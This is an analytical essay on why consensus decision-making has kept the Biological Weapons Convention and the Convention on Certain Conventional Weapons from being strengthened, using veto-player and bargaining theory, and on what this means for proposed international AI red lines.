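# Why technology treaties go unstrengthened under consensus rules: biological weapons, autonomous weapons and AI red lines

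## What do the two treaties require, and what would strengthening them mean?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are arms control treaties whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no participating state formally objects. The BWC, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons outright. The CCW, which dates from 1980, limits how armed forces may use particular conventional weapons, such as landmines and incendiary bombs.

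A large share of each treaty's members have tried to add binding rules and failed. BWC members negotiated over a system for checking compliance from 1995 until the talks collapsed in 2001. Since 2017, a CCW expert group has discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In November 2026 the CCW's members again ended a conference without agreeing to negotiate binding rules on them. Both failures matter for current proposals for AI red lines (international prohibitions on specified AI behaviours or uses) because an AI treaty might begin with modest obligations and rely on its members to tighten them later.

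Judging whether a treaty has been strengthened requires comparing it with its founding terms, the binding obligations it contained when it entered into force.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC has fifteen articles. It had 187 members in September 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). Prior (2026) counts 189 in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

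Under Article I, the main prohibition, members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. This wording means a member may not keep a stockpile in order to retaliate, which closed a gap in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war, but several states had joined it while reserving the right to retaliate, which in effect turned it into a promise not to use such weapons first.

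Article I bans agents by purpose instead of listing forbidden ones, an approach that arms control specialists call the general purpose criterion. The same bacterial culture is lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, explains why the ban was drafted this way. Drug companies grow dangerous pathogens to make vaccines, doctors treat some neurological diseases with botulinum toxin, and defensive research needs samples of the agents it defends against, so a flat ban on these agents would have stopped legitimate work. A ban by purpose also covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972, so a state cannot escape it by engineering a new organism.

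This criterion makes compliance hard to judge from the outside. Tucker gives the example of a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The manufacturer first produces a large quantity of the live toxin and inactivates it only late in the process, so for much of the production run a vaccine plant holds material that a weapons plant would also hold. An inspector who found it would still have to judge what the state meant to do with it. In the 1990s Russia argued that the criterion was too vague for inspectors to apply and asked for definitions of banned agents, activities and quantities. Most other delegations refused because they thought any list would be incomplete and a violator could exploit the omissions. Tucker suggested leaving Article I alone and using lists for narrower purposes, such as specifying which facilities governments should declare.

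Verification, in arms control, means the declarations, visits and investigations states use to judge whether a member is keeping its obligations. The BWC did not oblige members to declare their laboratories in 1972, and it still does not. It also gives inspectors no right to enter them and sets up no organisation to inspect them. A small Implementation Support Unit within the UN handles administration, and the convention's entire annual budget is just over $2.1 million.

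Other arms control agreements of the period had stronger verification. The lawyer Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, an introductory note from 2021, points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America created its own agency, and the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles with satellites and radar. Biological facilities are harder to monitor than missile silos, but the negotiating history suggests that this only partly explains why the BWC lacks verification. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, a review of Jez Littlewood's history of the later protocol talks, describes the final text as essentially a bilateral deal. Britain had offered a draft convention in 1969, which Washington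 and Moscow reworked, dropping all formal verification provisions, and presented to everyone else as settled. The BWC's original terms were therefore close to what its two most powerful members would accept.

Four other articles come up repeatedly in later disputes.

The treaty offers Articles V and VI in place of verification. Under Article V, members agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. If that fails, Article VI lets a member lodge a complaint, with evidence, at the UN Security Council, which may investigate. This process is weak because any of the Council's five veto-holding members can block an inquiry into itself or an ally. In 1979 an unusual outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk pointed to a secret weapons programme, which senior defectors later confirmed. Yet Tucker, who called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement" in both of his articles,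 wrote that as of 1998 the Council had never opened an investigation under the BWC.

Articles III and X both concern trade, and they are in tension. Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons or help anyone acquire them. Article X requires members to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The same equipment, such as a fermenter, can fall under either article. Industrialised countries have tended to treat the BWC as a security agreement and to defend their export controls, while many developing countries have seen little value in the treaty unless it also widens their access to technology. Transfer controls were still among the most contested subjects at an August 2026 session of the working group on strengthening the BWC, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working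 to Keep Up* (2026).

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The CCW, by contrast, is a framework. Its main text, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), has eleven articles and does not itself ban any weapon. It sets rules for joining, amending and leaving the treaty. The restrictions on weapons are in protocols, separate legal instruments attached to the treaty that bind only the states that accept them. The original convention came with three protocols, covering weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons.

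A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may accept others at any time, so members' obligations can differ considerably. Each protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it. If one party to a war has not accepted a protocol, those that have remain bound by it in their dealings with each other.

The convention is also narrower than the BWC because it covers only the use of weapons in armed conflict, not their development or possession. The 1980 text has no system of declarations, inspections or complaints.

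Autonomous weapons came to the CCW partly because members can add new subjects to the treaty. Article 8 lets any member propose a protocol on a category of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes this ability to deal with emerging weapons as a distinctive feature of the treaty, and members had already used it in the 1990s to ban lasers designed to blind. The treaty's membership was also an attraction, because the 128 parties include the United States and Russia, whose armed forces are among those a rule on autonomous weapons most needs to reach. The preamble stresses the wish for such "militarily significant States" to join. Because the CCW decides by consensus, however, either country can block a new rule.

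### The vocabulary of treaty change

Unanimity requires every state to actively agree, whereas consensus allows a state that dislikes a proposal to stay silent and let it through. A state determined to block a proposal can do so under either rule. The Ad Hoc Group, the body of BWC members that negotiated the failed protocol, worked by consensus, so any participant with a serious objection could prevent agreement. An objecting state, or holdout, refuses a stronger obligation that most other members would accept.

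Members usually take the larger decisions at a review conference, where they assess the treaty and settle what work comes next. BWC members have held nine, roughly one every five years, and the tenth is due in 2027. The CCW's text sets no regular timetable, so its members have scheduled later conferences at earlier ones. At the second, for instance, they decided to hold the next no later than 2006, according to United Nations records. The seventh took place in November 2026.

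Between conferences, smaller bodies work under a mandate, the decision that sets what they may discuss, draft or negotiate. Tucker noted in 1998 that Russia's proposed definitions would have amounted to amending the BWC, which lay outside the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. In November 2026, CCW members argued into the early hours over one verb in the expert group's mandate. Løvold reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", and the members settled on an instruction to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 for the task, and the members put off deciding whether the result will be binding, according to the legal news service Jurist in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

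### Four kinds of change

Diplomats and campaigners use "strengthening" loosely, for anything from a new prohibition to a new reporting form. Deciding whether a treaty has gone beyond its original terms requires a stricter test. Changes to the BWC and the CCW fall into four kinds, and only two of them add to members' legal obligations.

| Kind of change | What it does | Example | Strengthening? |
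|---|---|---|---|
| Binding obligation | Creates or widens a legal duty | CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes |
| Binding verification | Obliges members to submit to checks | Draft BWC protocol of 2001, never adopted | Yes |
| Voluntary measure | Asks members to act, with no legal duty | BWC data exchanges, agreed in 1986 | No |
| Agreed interpretation | Records what the existing words cover | BWC statements that Article I rules out use | No |

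In practice, a voluntary measure can closely resemble verification. In 1986 BWC members agreed on confidence-building measures, under which governments exchange information about research centres, biodefence programmes and, after later revisions, vaccine plants. Governments would have to declare much of the same information under a verification system. But the commitment is political, so a government that submits nothing breaks no treaty obligation. According to Tucker's review, only a minority of members filed regularly in the early years.

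Agreed interpretations are the harder case, because they can look like new prohibitions. Article I does not include "use" among its verbs, which run from "develop" to "retain". Several review conferences have since affirmed that using biological agents for anything other than peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of Article I. This is a valuable clarification of an existing duty, but it adds little in substance, because a state cannot use a weapon that it has not made, acquired or kept. Tuzmukhamedov finds further support for this reading in the original wording, which already bans equipment designed to use such agents in armed conflict.

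New law can also come from outside the treaty. In 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which is binding and forbids all states from helping non-state actors obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This duty is similar to the one in Article III, but because the Council created it, it is not evidence that the BWC's members can tighten their treaty.

By this test, the BWC's terms have not changed since it was founded. Its members had made no amendments when Tuzmukhamedov wrote in 2021, and they have never added a protocol. They have added voluntary measures, the support unit and shared interpretations of the text, but none of these requires a government to open a laboratory to outsiders. Compliance and verification were still on the working group's agenda in August 2026. That December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention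 provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

The CCW, by contrast, has gained new binding rules. *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for governments thinking of joining, lists four additions between 1995 and 2003: two new protocols, a revised protocol on mines, and an amendment that extended several of the rules to civil wars.

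The description does fit the CCW's work on autonomous weapons, where the members have adopted no protocol. The general law of armed conflict applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Russia argues that this is sufficient, while a majority of the governments at the 2026 conference held that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. The mandate the members agreed on does not change anyone's obligations. If the expert group produces a protocol, the members adopt it and enough of them join, this would strengthen the CCW on this subject for the first time. A non-binding framework, which the mandate also allows, would be one more voluntary measure.

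## Do the rules really require every state to agree?

The BWC's written rules do not require every state to agree. Its review conferences have had a voting rule since the first one in 1980, which lets a two-thirds majority carry a decision over other members' objections, but by December 2024 members had never used it. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), one of independent expert Richard Guthrie's many reports from BWC meetings, called voting "an unprecedented step". The bodies that members set up to draft stronger obligations could not vote on them, because members had told them to work by consensus. In the CCW, too, the consensus requirement comes more from members' own decisions and habits than from the treaty.

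### The voting rule

Rule 28 of the BWC review conferences' rules of procedure lets a simple majority settle matters of procedure. A decision on substance takes four steps:

1. Delegates make every effort to reach consensus, and may not vote until they have exhausted those efforts.
2. If the matter still comes up for a vote, the conference president postpones the vote for 48 hours.
3. During the delay the president looks for a general agreement, with the help of a committee of senior conference officers, and reports back.
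4. If there is still no agreement, the conference votes. A proposal passes if two-thirds of the states voting support it and those supporters are also a majority of all the states taking part in the conference.

The *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, from one of the earlier review conferences, add that abstentions do not count as votes. The president decides whether a matter is procedural or substantive, and a simple majority can overturn that decision.

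The second condition in the last step matters when many states abstain. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists 137 participating delegations. If all of them had voted, a proposal would have needed 92 votes, so it could have passed with 97 in favour and 40 against. If 47 had abstained, two-thirds of the remaining 90 would have been 60, but the proposal would still have needed 69 votes, a majority of the 137.

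In 1979 a preparatory committee borrowed this rule for the BWC from the first review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and of the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed, according to *Return to Geneva* (2002) by Nicholas Sims, a scholar of the BWC at the London School of Economics. Sims found that the rule's wording had not changed since. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, found the rule again in the 2016 conference's draft rules. Guthrie's report shows that BWC rules still allowed voting at the end of 2024.

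### Why members have not voted

Sims wrote his paper while a review conference was suspended, and asked whether its members should vote when they returned. In December 2001, less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States had proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group. The other members had agreed to adjourn for eleven months rather than let the conference collapse.

He saw good reasons not to call a vote. Many delegates regarded voting as divisive and as an admission of failure. It might encourage states to vote at NPT review conferences, which had the same rule. Overriding an American veto by vote could also push the United States further away from BWC diplomacy. But he thought a vote was better than repeatedly suspending the conference, and that another adjournment without a final declaration would damage the BWC's credibility. He dismissed the worry about the NPT as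 speculative and saw no reason to put it ahead of the BWC's interests.

Sims concluded that members should vote only as a last resort, and on as little as possible. He wanted them to vote on the final declaration's section about future work only if the United States did not withdraw its proposal, and to settle the rest by consensus.

The 48-hour delay makes even this difficult. Revill and colleagues point out that a president is unlikely to have exhausted all efforts at consensus before the final day, when it is too late to wait two more days. Sims had worked backwards from the planned close of the conference on Friday 22 November 2002, which meant delegates would have had to identify the issues for a vote by the Wednesday. Final compromises come only when time is very short, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A vote is possible if someone plans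 for it, but the president would have to declare a deadlock while governments were still holding back their concessions.

The political obstacle is probably larger. The experts whom Revill and colleagues interviewed generally advised against voting because it could backfire and divide the members. Guthrie points to states' self-interest and says most do not want to be in the minority on a later question. For example, a Western government that would happily outvote Russia on verification could itself lose a vote on whether importing countries may challenge its refusals to export equipment. Consensus protects it from that loss but leaves verification deadlocked.

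The same reluctance exists in other arms control forums. *What can be done to support meaningful and inclusive disarmament outcomes* (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), observes that states often treat consensus as the default even where the rules allow voting, and that they widely believe it gives a decision legitimacy and universal reach.

### Bodies that may not vote

The Ad Hoc Group gave up the option of voting at its first session. The special conference that created it in 1994 had the usual voting rule, but the group replaced all six paragraphs of Rule 28 with a single sentence requiring it to work and decide by consensus, as Sims records. So when the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, the other members could not adopt it within the group.

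Sims thought they could do so elsewhere. The reconvened review conference could decide by a two-thirds vote to call a second special conference, send it the draft protocol and authorise it to adopt the text, again by two-thirds if necessary. The Ad Hoc Group's rules did not prevent this.

It is unclear whether the chairman's draft would have won a vote. About 50 members had expressed broad support for it in July 2001, with varying reservations. Under Rule 28, fifty votes could have carried it only if fewer than a hundred states took part and no more than 25 voted against. Supporters would probably have needed to win over many other governments, some of which would have hesitated to defy Washington.

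BWC members set up the current working group in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group adopted the review conference's rules, including Rule 28. But its mandate also requires it to conduct its work and adopt its final report by consensus, so the voting rule appears to have no role in its decisions on substance.

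The group can only make recommendations, however. Its report goes to the review conference due in 2027, where members could vote if they adopt the customary rules. If the group fails to agree on a report, a member could still submit parts of the draft as its own proposal, because the customary rules do not require proposals to come from an agreed report.

Members can also call a special conference before then. In December 2024 Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the governments responsible for convening one would do so if a majority of members asked, so a single objector cannot prevent it. But Guthrie questioned whether such a conference could agree on anything without a vote.

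### Amending the treaty itself

Under Article XI of the BWC, any member may propose an amendment and no state has a veto. According to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an amendment takes effect for the states that have accepted it once a majority of all members have done so. Any other member is bound only from the date it accepts. With 189 members, a majority is 95.

In principle, then, 95 governments could add inspections to the BWC and apply them among themselves while Russia or the United States kept its existing obligations. They have never done so, probably in part because the amendment would leave members with two different sets of duties, and those most suspicious of a particular country still couldn't inspect its laboratories unless it accepted the amendment.

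### The CCW

Article 8 of the CCW, which covers both amendments and new protocols, does not use the word "consensus". A majority of the parties can have a conference called if that majority numbers at least eighteen. The conference may then agree on a new protocol "with the full participation of all States represented", and it adopts the protocol in the same way as the original convention. The article sets no voting threshold and does not define "full participation", which could mean that every state present must agree or only that each must be able to take part.

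Consensus in the CCW therefore rests on its members' decisions and customs. For autonomous weapons, members wrote the words "by consensus" into the expert group's new mandate. A later conference could in theory remove those words, but it too would decide by consensus. Jurist reported that Russia and the United States both opposed a treaty mandate in November, and either could block the change.

### Where one state can stop the work

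Before members can make a final decision on a new obligation, they have to agree on an agenda and rules for the meeting, a mandate, the wording of a draft and usually a report of each session. One state can stop or delay the work at any of these stages.

One state can block a meeting's work before discussion starts. At the BWC's annual Meeting of States Parties (MSP) in December 2023, Russia objected to the programme of work because it gave non-governmental organisations time to speak. Nearly 40 delegations disagreed, according to *The opening day of the BWC MSP* (2023), a report by Guthrie for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP). Russia then said it would accept the rules of procedure only if the meeting applied them exactly as written. Rule 28 lets a simple majority settle procedural matters, which a timetable dispute appears to be, but it was not in force because the meeting had not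 yet adopted any rules. The meeting ended with neither rules nor a programme. It adopted only "a very thin report" containing the dates of the next year's meetings, according to BWPP's *The closing day of the 2023 BWC MSP* (2023).

The dispute also affected the next two meetings. In 2024 none of the three regional groups would nominate a chair, and Guthrie thought the risk of more procedural trouble may have put off volunteers. A Bulgarian ambassador eventually took the post solely to get a report adopted. That meeting used about 25 of its 1,080 scheduled minutes, according to CBW Events' *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024). In 2025 Russia repeated its objections and the meeting opened and closed on the same day, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). In all three years, a disagreement largely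 about outside observers kept members from holding their annual debate on everything else.

An objecting state can refuse a mandate, as Russia did over the word "negotiate" in the CCW, or accept it and later dispute its meaning. In December 2024 most members of the BWC working group wanted to move ahead with two new mechanisms, one to advise on science and one to support cooperation between countries. Late in the process, Russia argued that the mandate did not allow this until the group had finished all its other work. The Italian ambassador who had presided over the conference that wrote the mandate disagreed, but the plan did not go ahead.

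Every delegation can also object to draft wording. In August 2026 the United States alone declined to join a consensus on a phrase about the geographical and gender balance of scientific experts. By the end of that month, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report, some of it only in informal talks. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and if the report as a whole fails, no state has to stand by what it accepted earlier.

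States can block even the record of a meeting. The Ad Hoc Group could not agree on a purely procedural report in August 2001, and the working group's session in December 2024 closed without one.

The last opportunity to object comes at adoption. At the end of the 2022 review conference, members failed to reach consensus on a final declaration reviewing the treaty, but they adopted a separate set of decisions, including the one that created the working group. One objection therefore does not always block every decision. It can also weaken a text without defeating it. According to CBW Events, Iran weakened the results of both the 2016 and 2022 conferences by withholding consensus or threatening to.

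### Blocking a text and refusing to join it

A state can avoid new obligations without a veto. If two-thirds of the BWC's members adopted a protocol, the remaining third could decline to join it and keep their existing duties unchanged. The same is true of an amendment under Article XI and of any new CCW protocol.

A government that blocks the adoption of an obligation prevents willing members from taking it on within the treaty, even if they intend to apply it only among themselves. Those members must then drop the idea, settle for something weaker or negotiate in another forum.

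Voting would remove that power but would not oblige any state to join. Sims's plan might have given the BWC a verification protocol in 2002 or soon after, but the United States could still have stayed out, and inspectors would then have had no right to enter an American laboratory.

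## How can one objecting state keep a treaty from being strengthened?

Under a consensus rule, members can strengthen a treaty only as far as the most reluctant of them will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. He argued that when states can make joint rules only by agreement, they end up with "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

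Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace the law to three assumptions. A decision needs the consent of every state it applies to. Governments choose by comparing the consequences they expect. Each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal qualified the law by noting that argument, pressure or compensation can sometimes move a reluctant state, and in 1998 he wrote that only a state whose participation is indispensable has a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, entered into force although the United States had repudiated it.

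Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, developed a related theory for national governments. He calls anyone who must agree before a policy can change a "veto player", and argues that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises and their preferences move further apart. Under his theory the existing policy tends to survive, whether it is weak or strong, while under Underdal's the weakest proposal tends to win. When a treaty's existing terms are the weakest option on offer, both theories predict that those terms will stay in place.

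### A worked example

In a simple model of a treaty with five members, the existing treaty has a strength of 0 and higher numbers mean stricter obligations. Each member has an ideal strength and accepts any proposal that is closer to its ideal than 0 is. A state with an ideal of 4 accepts 7, which is 3 away, because 0 is 4 away, but it rejects 9, which is 5 away. Each state's limit is therefore twice its ideal.

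| State | Ideal strength | Strongest proposal it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 12 |
| D | 7 | 14 |
| E | 10 | 20 |

(Exactly at its limit a state is indifferent, and the example assumes that it then lets the proposal through.)

If all five states must agree, no treaty stronger than 2 can pass, because A would object. If four votes are enough, the others can proceed without A, and the limit rises to 8, the most B will accept. If three votes are enough, the limit is 12. Most of the gain comes from giving up unanimity, since allowing one state to be outvoted quadruples the limit.

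The result also depends on who writes the proposal. Tsebelis (2000) shows in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks its favourite from the outcomes the others will accept. Under unanimity E would propose 2, and A would propose 1, which all the others prefer to nothing. If three votes were enough and any state could propose amendments, proposals would drift towards C's ideal of 6 rather than the ideal of the most enthusiastic state, because three states prefer 6 to anything higher and three prefer it to anything lower.

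Arms control has produced results like the 2 in this example. The 2001 UN conference on small arms was supposed to negotiate a binding instrument, but its members adopted a political programme by consensus instead, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a 2026 paper by two UN disarmament officials, Ebo and Prizeman. The campaign group Article 36 counts that programme among the "lowest common denominator outcomes" of consensus.

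Suppose A's ideal is 0. A gains nothing from any proposal, so under unanimity it blocks even the smallest. The limit is still 8 when four votes are required and 12 when three are. If A's ideal were 3, the limit under unanimity would be 6. Changing either the rule or A's interests could therefore break the deadlock, so we cannot tell from the deadlock alone which matters more.

Tsebelis points to the European Community as a case where the voting rule changed but the members stayed the same. Its treaties allowed some majority voting, but its governments had made unanimity the norm. After they signed the Single European Act and began to use majority votes, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. This is good evidence that the rule matters, but it may not be the only cause, because governments that agree to give up their vetoes have probably already decided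 that they want the laws.

Unanimity also makes a treaty hard to weaken. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the state that most wanted a measure can veto its repeal. If the five states adopt 2, any of the others can stop A from returning to 1, which it prefers, and A can stop them from going higher. But if they adopt 1 as a modest start, A has its ideal treaty and will refuse any increase, including the 2 it would have accepted at the outset. Supporters who ask for too little at first, planning to tighten the treaty later, could therefore end up with a weaker treaty unless A's views change.

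### The effect of numbers

Real treaties have far more than five members. If each of the CCW's 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, the chance that all would accept would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. If each had a 95% chance, all would accept about once in 700 attempts. Under a two-thirds rule, either proposal would almost certainly pass.

But states do not decide independently. They belong to alliances and regional groups, and they often agree on joint statements before a meeting. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed that voting in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, shows deep and lasting divisions on many subjects. If the 128 states decided as ten blocs, each with a 99% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them would accept would be about 90%. The 28% figure therefore probably exaggerates the effect of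 membership size.

It is also misleading about repeated attempts. If members had an independent 28% chance of success each year, they would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in ten years. Decades of failure are hard to explain as bad luck among a large membership, and suggest that particular governments have lasting reasons to refuse.

Tsebelis's theory supports this reading. He shows that a new veto player changes nothing if its position lies between those of existing ones, and calls such a player "absorbed". Adding twenty states with ideals between 1 and 10 would leave the unanimity limit in the example at 2, but adding one with an ideal of 0.5 would cut it to 1. A large membership is a problem mainly because it is more likely to include a state with an extreme position.

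### Why governments keep the rule

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) explain why people might choose a rule that lets others block them. "External costs" are the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its interests. These fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity. "Decision-making costs" are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. These rise steeply near unanimity, because each member then has "a monopoly of an essential resource", its own consent. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, and for most purposes it requires less than unanimity.

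Buchanan and Tullock make an exception for decisions that could severely harm a member, such as changes to property rights. National security seems to belong in the same category. A government that fears losing an important weapon, or having to open a secret laboratory, may accept years of deadlock so that it can never be outvoted. But *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, counts failure to act together as a harm in itself. A state that feels threatened by its neighbours' weapons suffers that harm for as long as the talks are stuck.

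Buchanan and Tullock were thinking of citizens, whom a government can force to obey a majority decision. States usually face no such authority. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) ask which voting rule members would choose if nobody could make them comply.

In their model, a joint action brings each member a benefit B, but only if every member takes part. Taking part costs a supporter less than B and an opponent more than B. Members choose their voting rule before they know which side they will be on in future. If an outside body could enforce decisions, they would normally choose some form of majority rule, since each would expect to gain more from the votes it won than it lost from the others. Without enforcement, an outvoted member complies only if

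cost − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × U

The left side is what the member saves by defecting now. The right side is the value of everything it would lose, since the others punish a defector by ending cooperation. U is the member's average gain from each decision if cooperation continues, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next decision compared with the present one. Unanimity doesn't have to meet this condition, because it never requires members to act against their own interests.

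Maggi and Morelli give an example with two members, in which B is 1, a supporter's cost is 0.5 and an opponent's is 1.2. When the two disagree, acting together leaves the supporter 0.5 better off and the opponent 0.2 worse off, a joint gain of 0.3. If each is equally likely to be for or against, independently of the other, acting whenever either wants to gives each member an average of 0.2 per decision. But the outvoted member complies only if δ, the weight members put on the future, is at least 0.5. If δ is lower, unanimity is the best rule they can sustain.

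Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem, because an outvoted state gains just as much by defecting whether 60% or 90% of the members outvoted it, and only unanimity removes the temptation. According to the model, majority rule is easier to sustain where governments are stable, make joint decisions often and tend to agree. Members may also reserve unanimity for high-stakes subjects and vote on technical ones, as the European Union does with foreign policy and most of its market rules. Arms control has high stakes, deep divisions and review conferences years apart, so by these criteria it is a poor candidate for majority voting. However, the argument depends heavily on the assumption that an action fails unless everyone takes part.

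### How states use the power to block

The states in the five-member example answer every proposal honestly. Negotiators have more options than that.

A state that could accept a proposal may still withhold its consent to win concessions. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, whose members decide by unanimity, Turkey got the two applicants to lift arms embargoes and adopt new counter-terrorism policies, and the United States authorised a sale of F-16 fighter jets. Hanken's *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays* (2025), a summary of research at the Finnish business school, describes this case and similar tactics by Hungary in the European Union. In the example, even C, which would accept anything up to 12, could refuse 2 until another state offered it something in return.

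*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models players dividing a fixed benefit. Before each round, every player may commit to a minimum share, and each commitment holds with a certain probability. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which all the players make extreme demands, each hoping that the others' commitments will collapse, and agreement comes late. The delay gets worse as the number of players grows. If agreement needs the consent of all but one player, the delay disappears, because a proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so the players compete to ask for less.

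This gives a formal basis to a conjecture by Buchanan and Tullock. *The Costs of Decision-Making* cites towns that relax a zoning rule only if four-fifths of the neighbouring owners consent, and argues that 80% consent is much easier to obtain than 100%. Neither argument does much to explain a government that objects to the new obligation itself. The players in Miettinen and Vanberg's model all want a deal and disagree only over their shares, so the model fits a state that would agree in return for concessions better than one that would refuse any offer.

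Sometimes a state will consent only in exchange for something another state refuses to accept. In the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that works by consensus, some members give priority to a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Others want a treaty abolishing the weapons, or binding promises not to use them against states that have none. Ebo and Prizeman explain that these rival priorities have made it impossible to agree on a balanced programme of work, and the body has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

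States can also get around a disagreement by agreeing on words that leave it open. A and E could both accept an instruction to "consider options for strengthening the treaty", with A expecting 0 and E hoping for 10. The CCW's latest mandate on autonomous weapons is a compromise of this kind, because it leaves the legal status of the result undecided. Such wording has some value because it keeps the experts meeting, and governments do change their minds. But the dispute returns at a later meeting that also needs consensus, and the reluctant state has conceded very little. States may also reopen wording that members have already settled. Ebo and Prizeman report that some states now contest language on nuclear disarmament that earlier meetings adopted by consensus.

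Delay can benefit some states in treaty talks, although Miettinen and Vanberg treat it as a loss for everyone because all their players are waiting for a share of the benefit. A state with an ideal of 0 keeps exactly the treaty it wants for as long as the talks continue. A, with an ideal of 1, loses nothing by turning down 2, while E is 10 away from the existing treaty and would be only 8 away from the new one. The states that most want a stronger treaty therefore have more reason to hurry and make concessions. A government that benefits from delay can ask for another study or a clearer definition instead of formally objecting. A government with real doubts would make the same requests, so stalling is hard to prove.

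An objector may also have support from states that stay silent. Ebo and Prizeman warn that consensus lets states "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, which makes opposition look more isolated than it is. Suppose the example has a sixth state, F, with an ideal of 1.5 and a limit of 3. When A objects to a proposal of 5, F can stay silent and avoid the blame. If the other states then win A over by offering it something in return, they may expect the limit to rise to 8, but F will now object to anything above 3.

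Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament, blames Pakistan for the deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament in recent years and the United States for the deadlock before that. The deadlock continued after the objector changed, which suggests that more than one government had reasons to refuse, although the two were blocking different subjects. Under consensus, nobody records what the silent states think, so the number of visible objectors is only a minimum. But silence is not evidence of opposition, and without a vote or private information it is hard to tell how many states would have objected.

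### Where the assumptions are weak

The theory assumes that every state must consent, though treaties' written rules often don't require this. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those members use in practice. The assumption is therefore more realistic than the written rules suggest, including for the BWC's review conferences.

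A second assumption is that a state can object without consequences. Disarmament Insight (2012), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, wrote that an isolated member of the Conference on Disarmament had an unwritten duty not to block consensus except in an extreme case. Isolation does sometimes make a state give way. Hovi and Sprinz describe how, in 1980s talks on pollution from large power plants, other European governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave in. In July 2025 the United States let a UN working group adopt a report on cyber security and only dissociated itself from four paragraphs, including references to gender. But a government has much more reason to stand alone against inspections of its own laboratories than against a nonbinding report.

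The single scale is another simplification. In the example, a state that accepts 2 also accepts 1, but a real government might prefer strict inspections to none, and none to weak ones that would miss violations and give false reassurance. It would then reject a small step and accept a large one, so gradual strengthening would fail. Talks also cover several subjects at once. Developing countries might accept BWC inspections in return for easier access to biotechnology, but that package could lose the support of countries that want to keep their export controls.

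Underdal's assumption that states ignore each other's gains is doubtful for weapons. A government may refuse a rule that would make it safer if it thinks a rival would benefit more. Members may then fail to agree even on measures that each would otherwise accept, which makes the result weaker than his law predicts.

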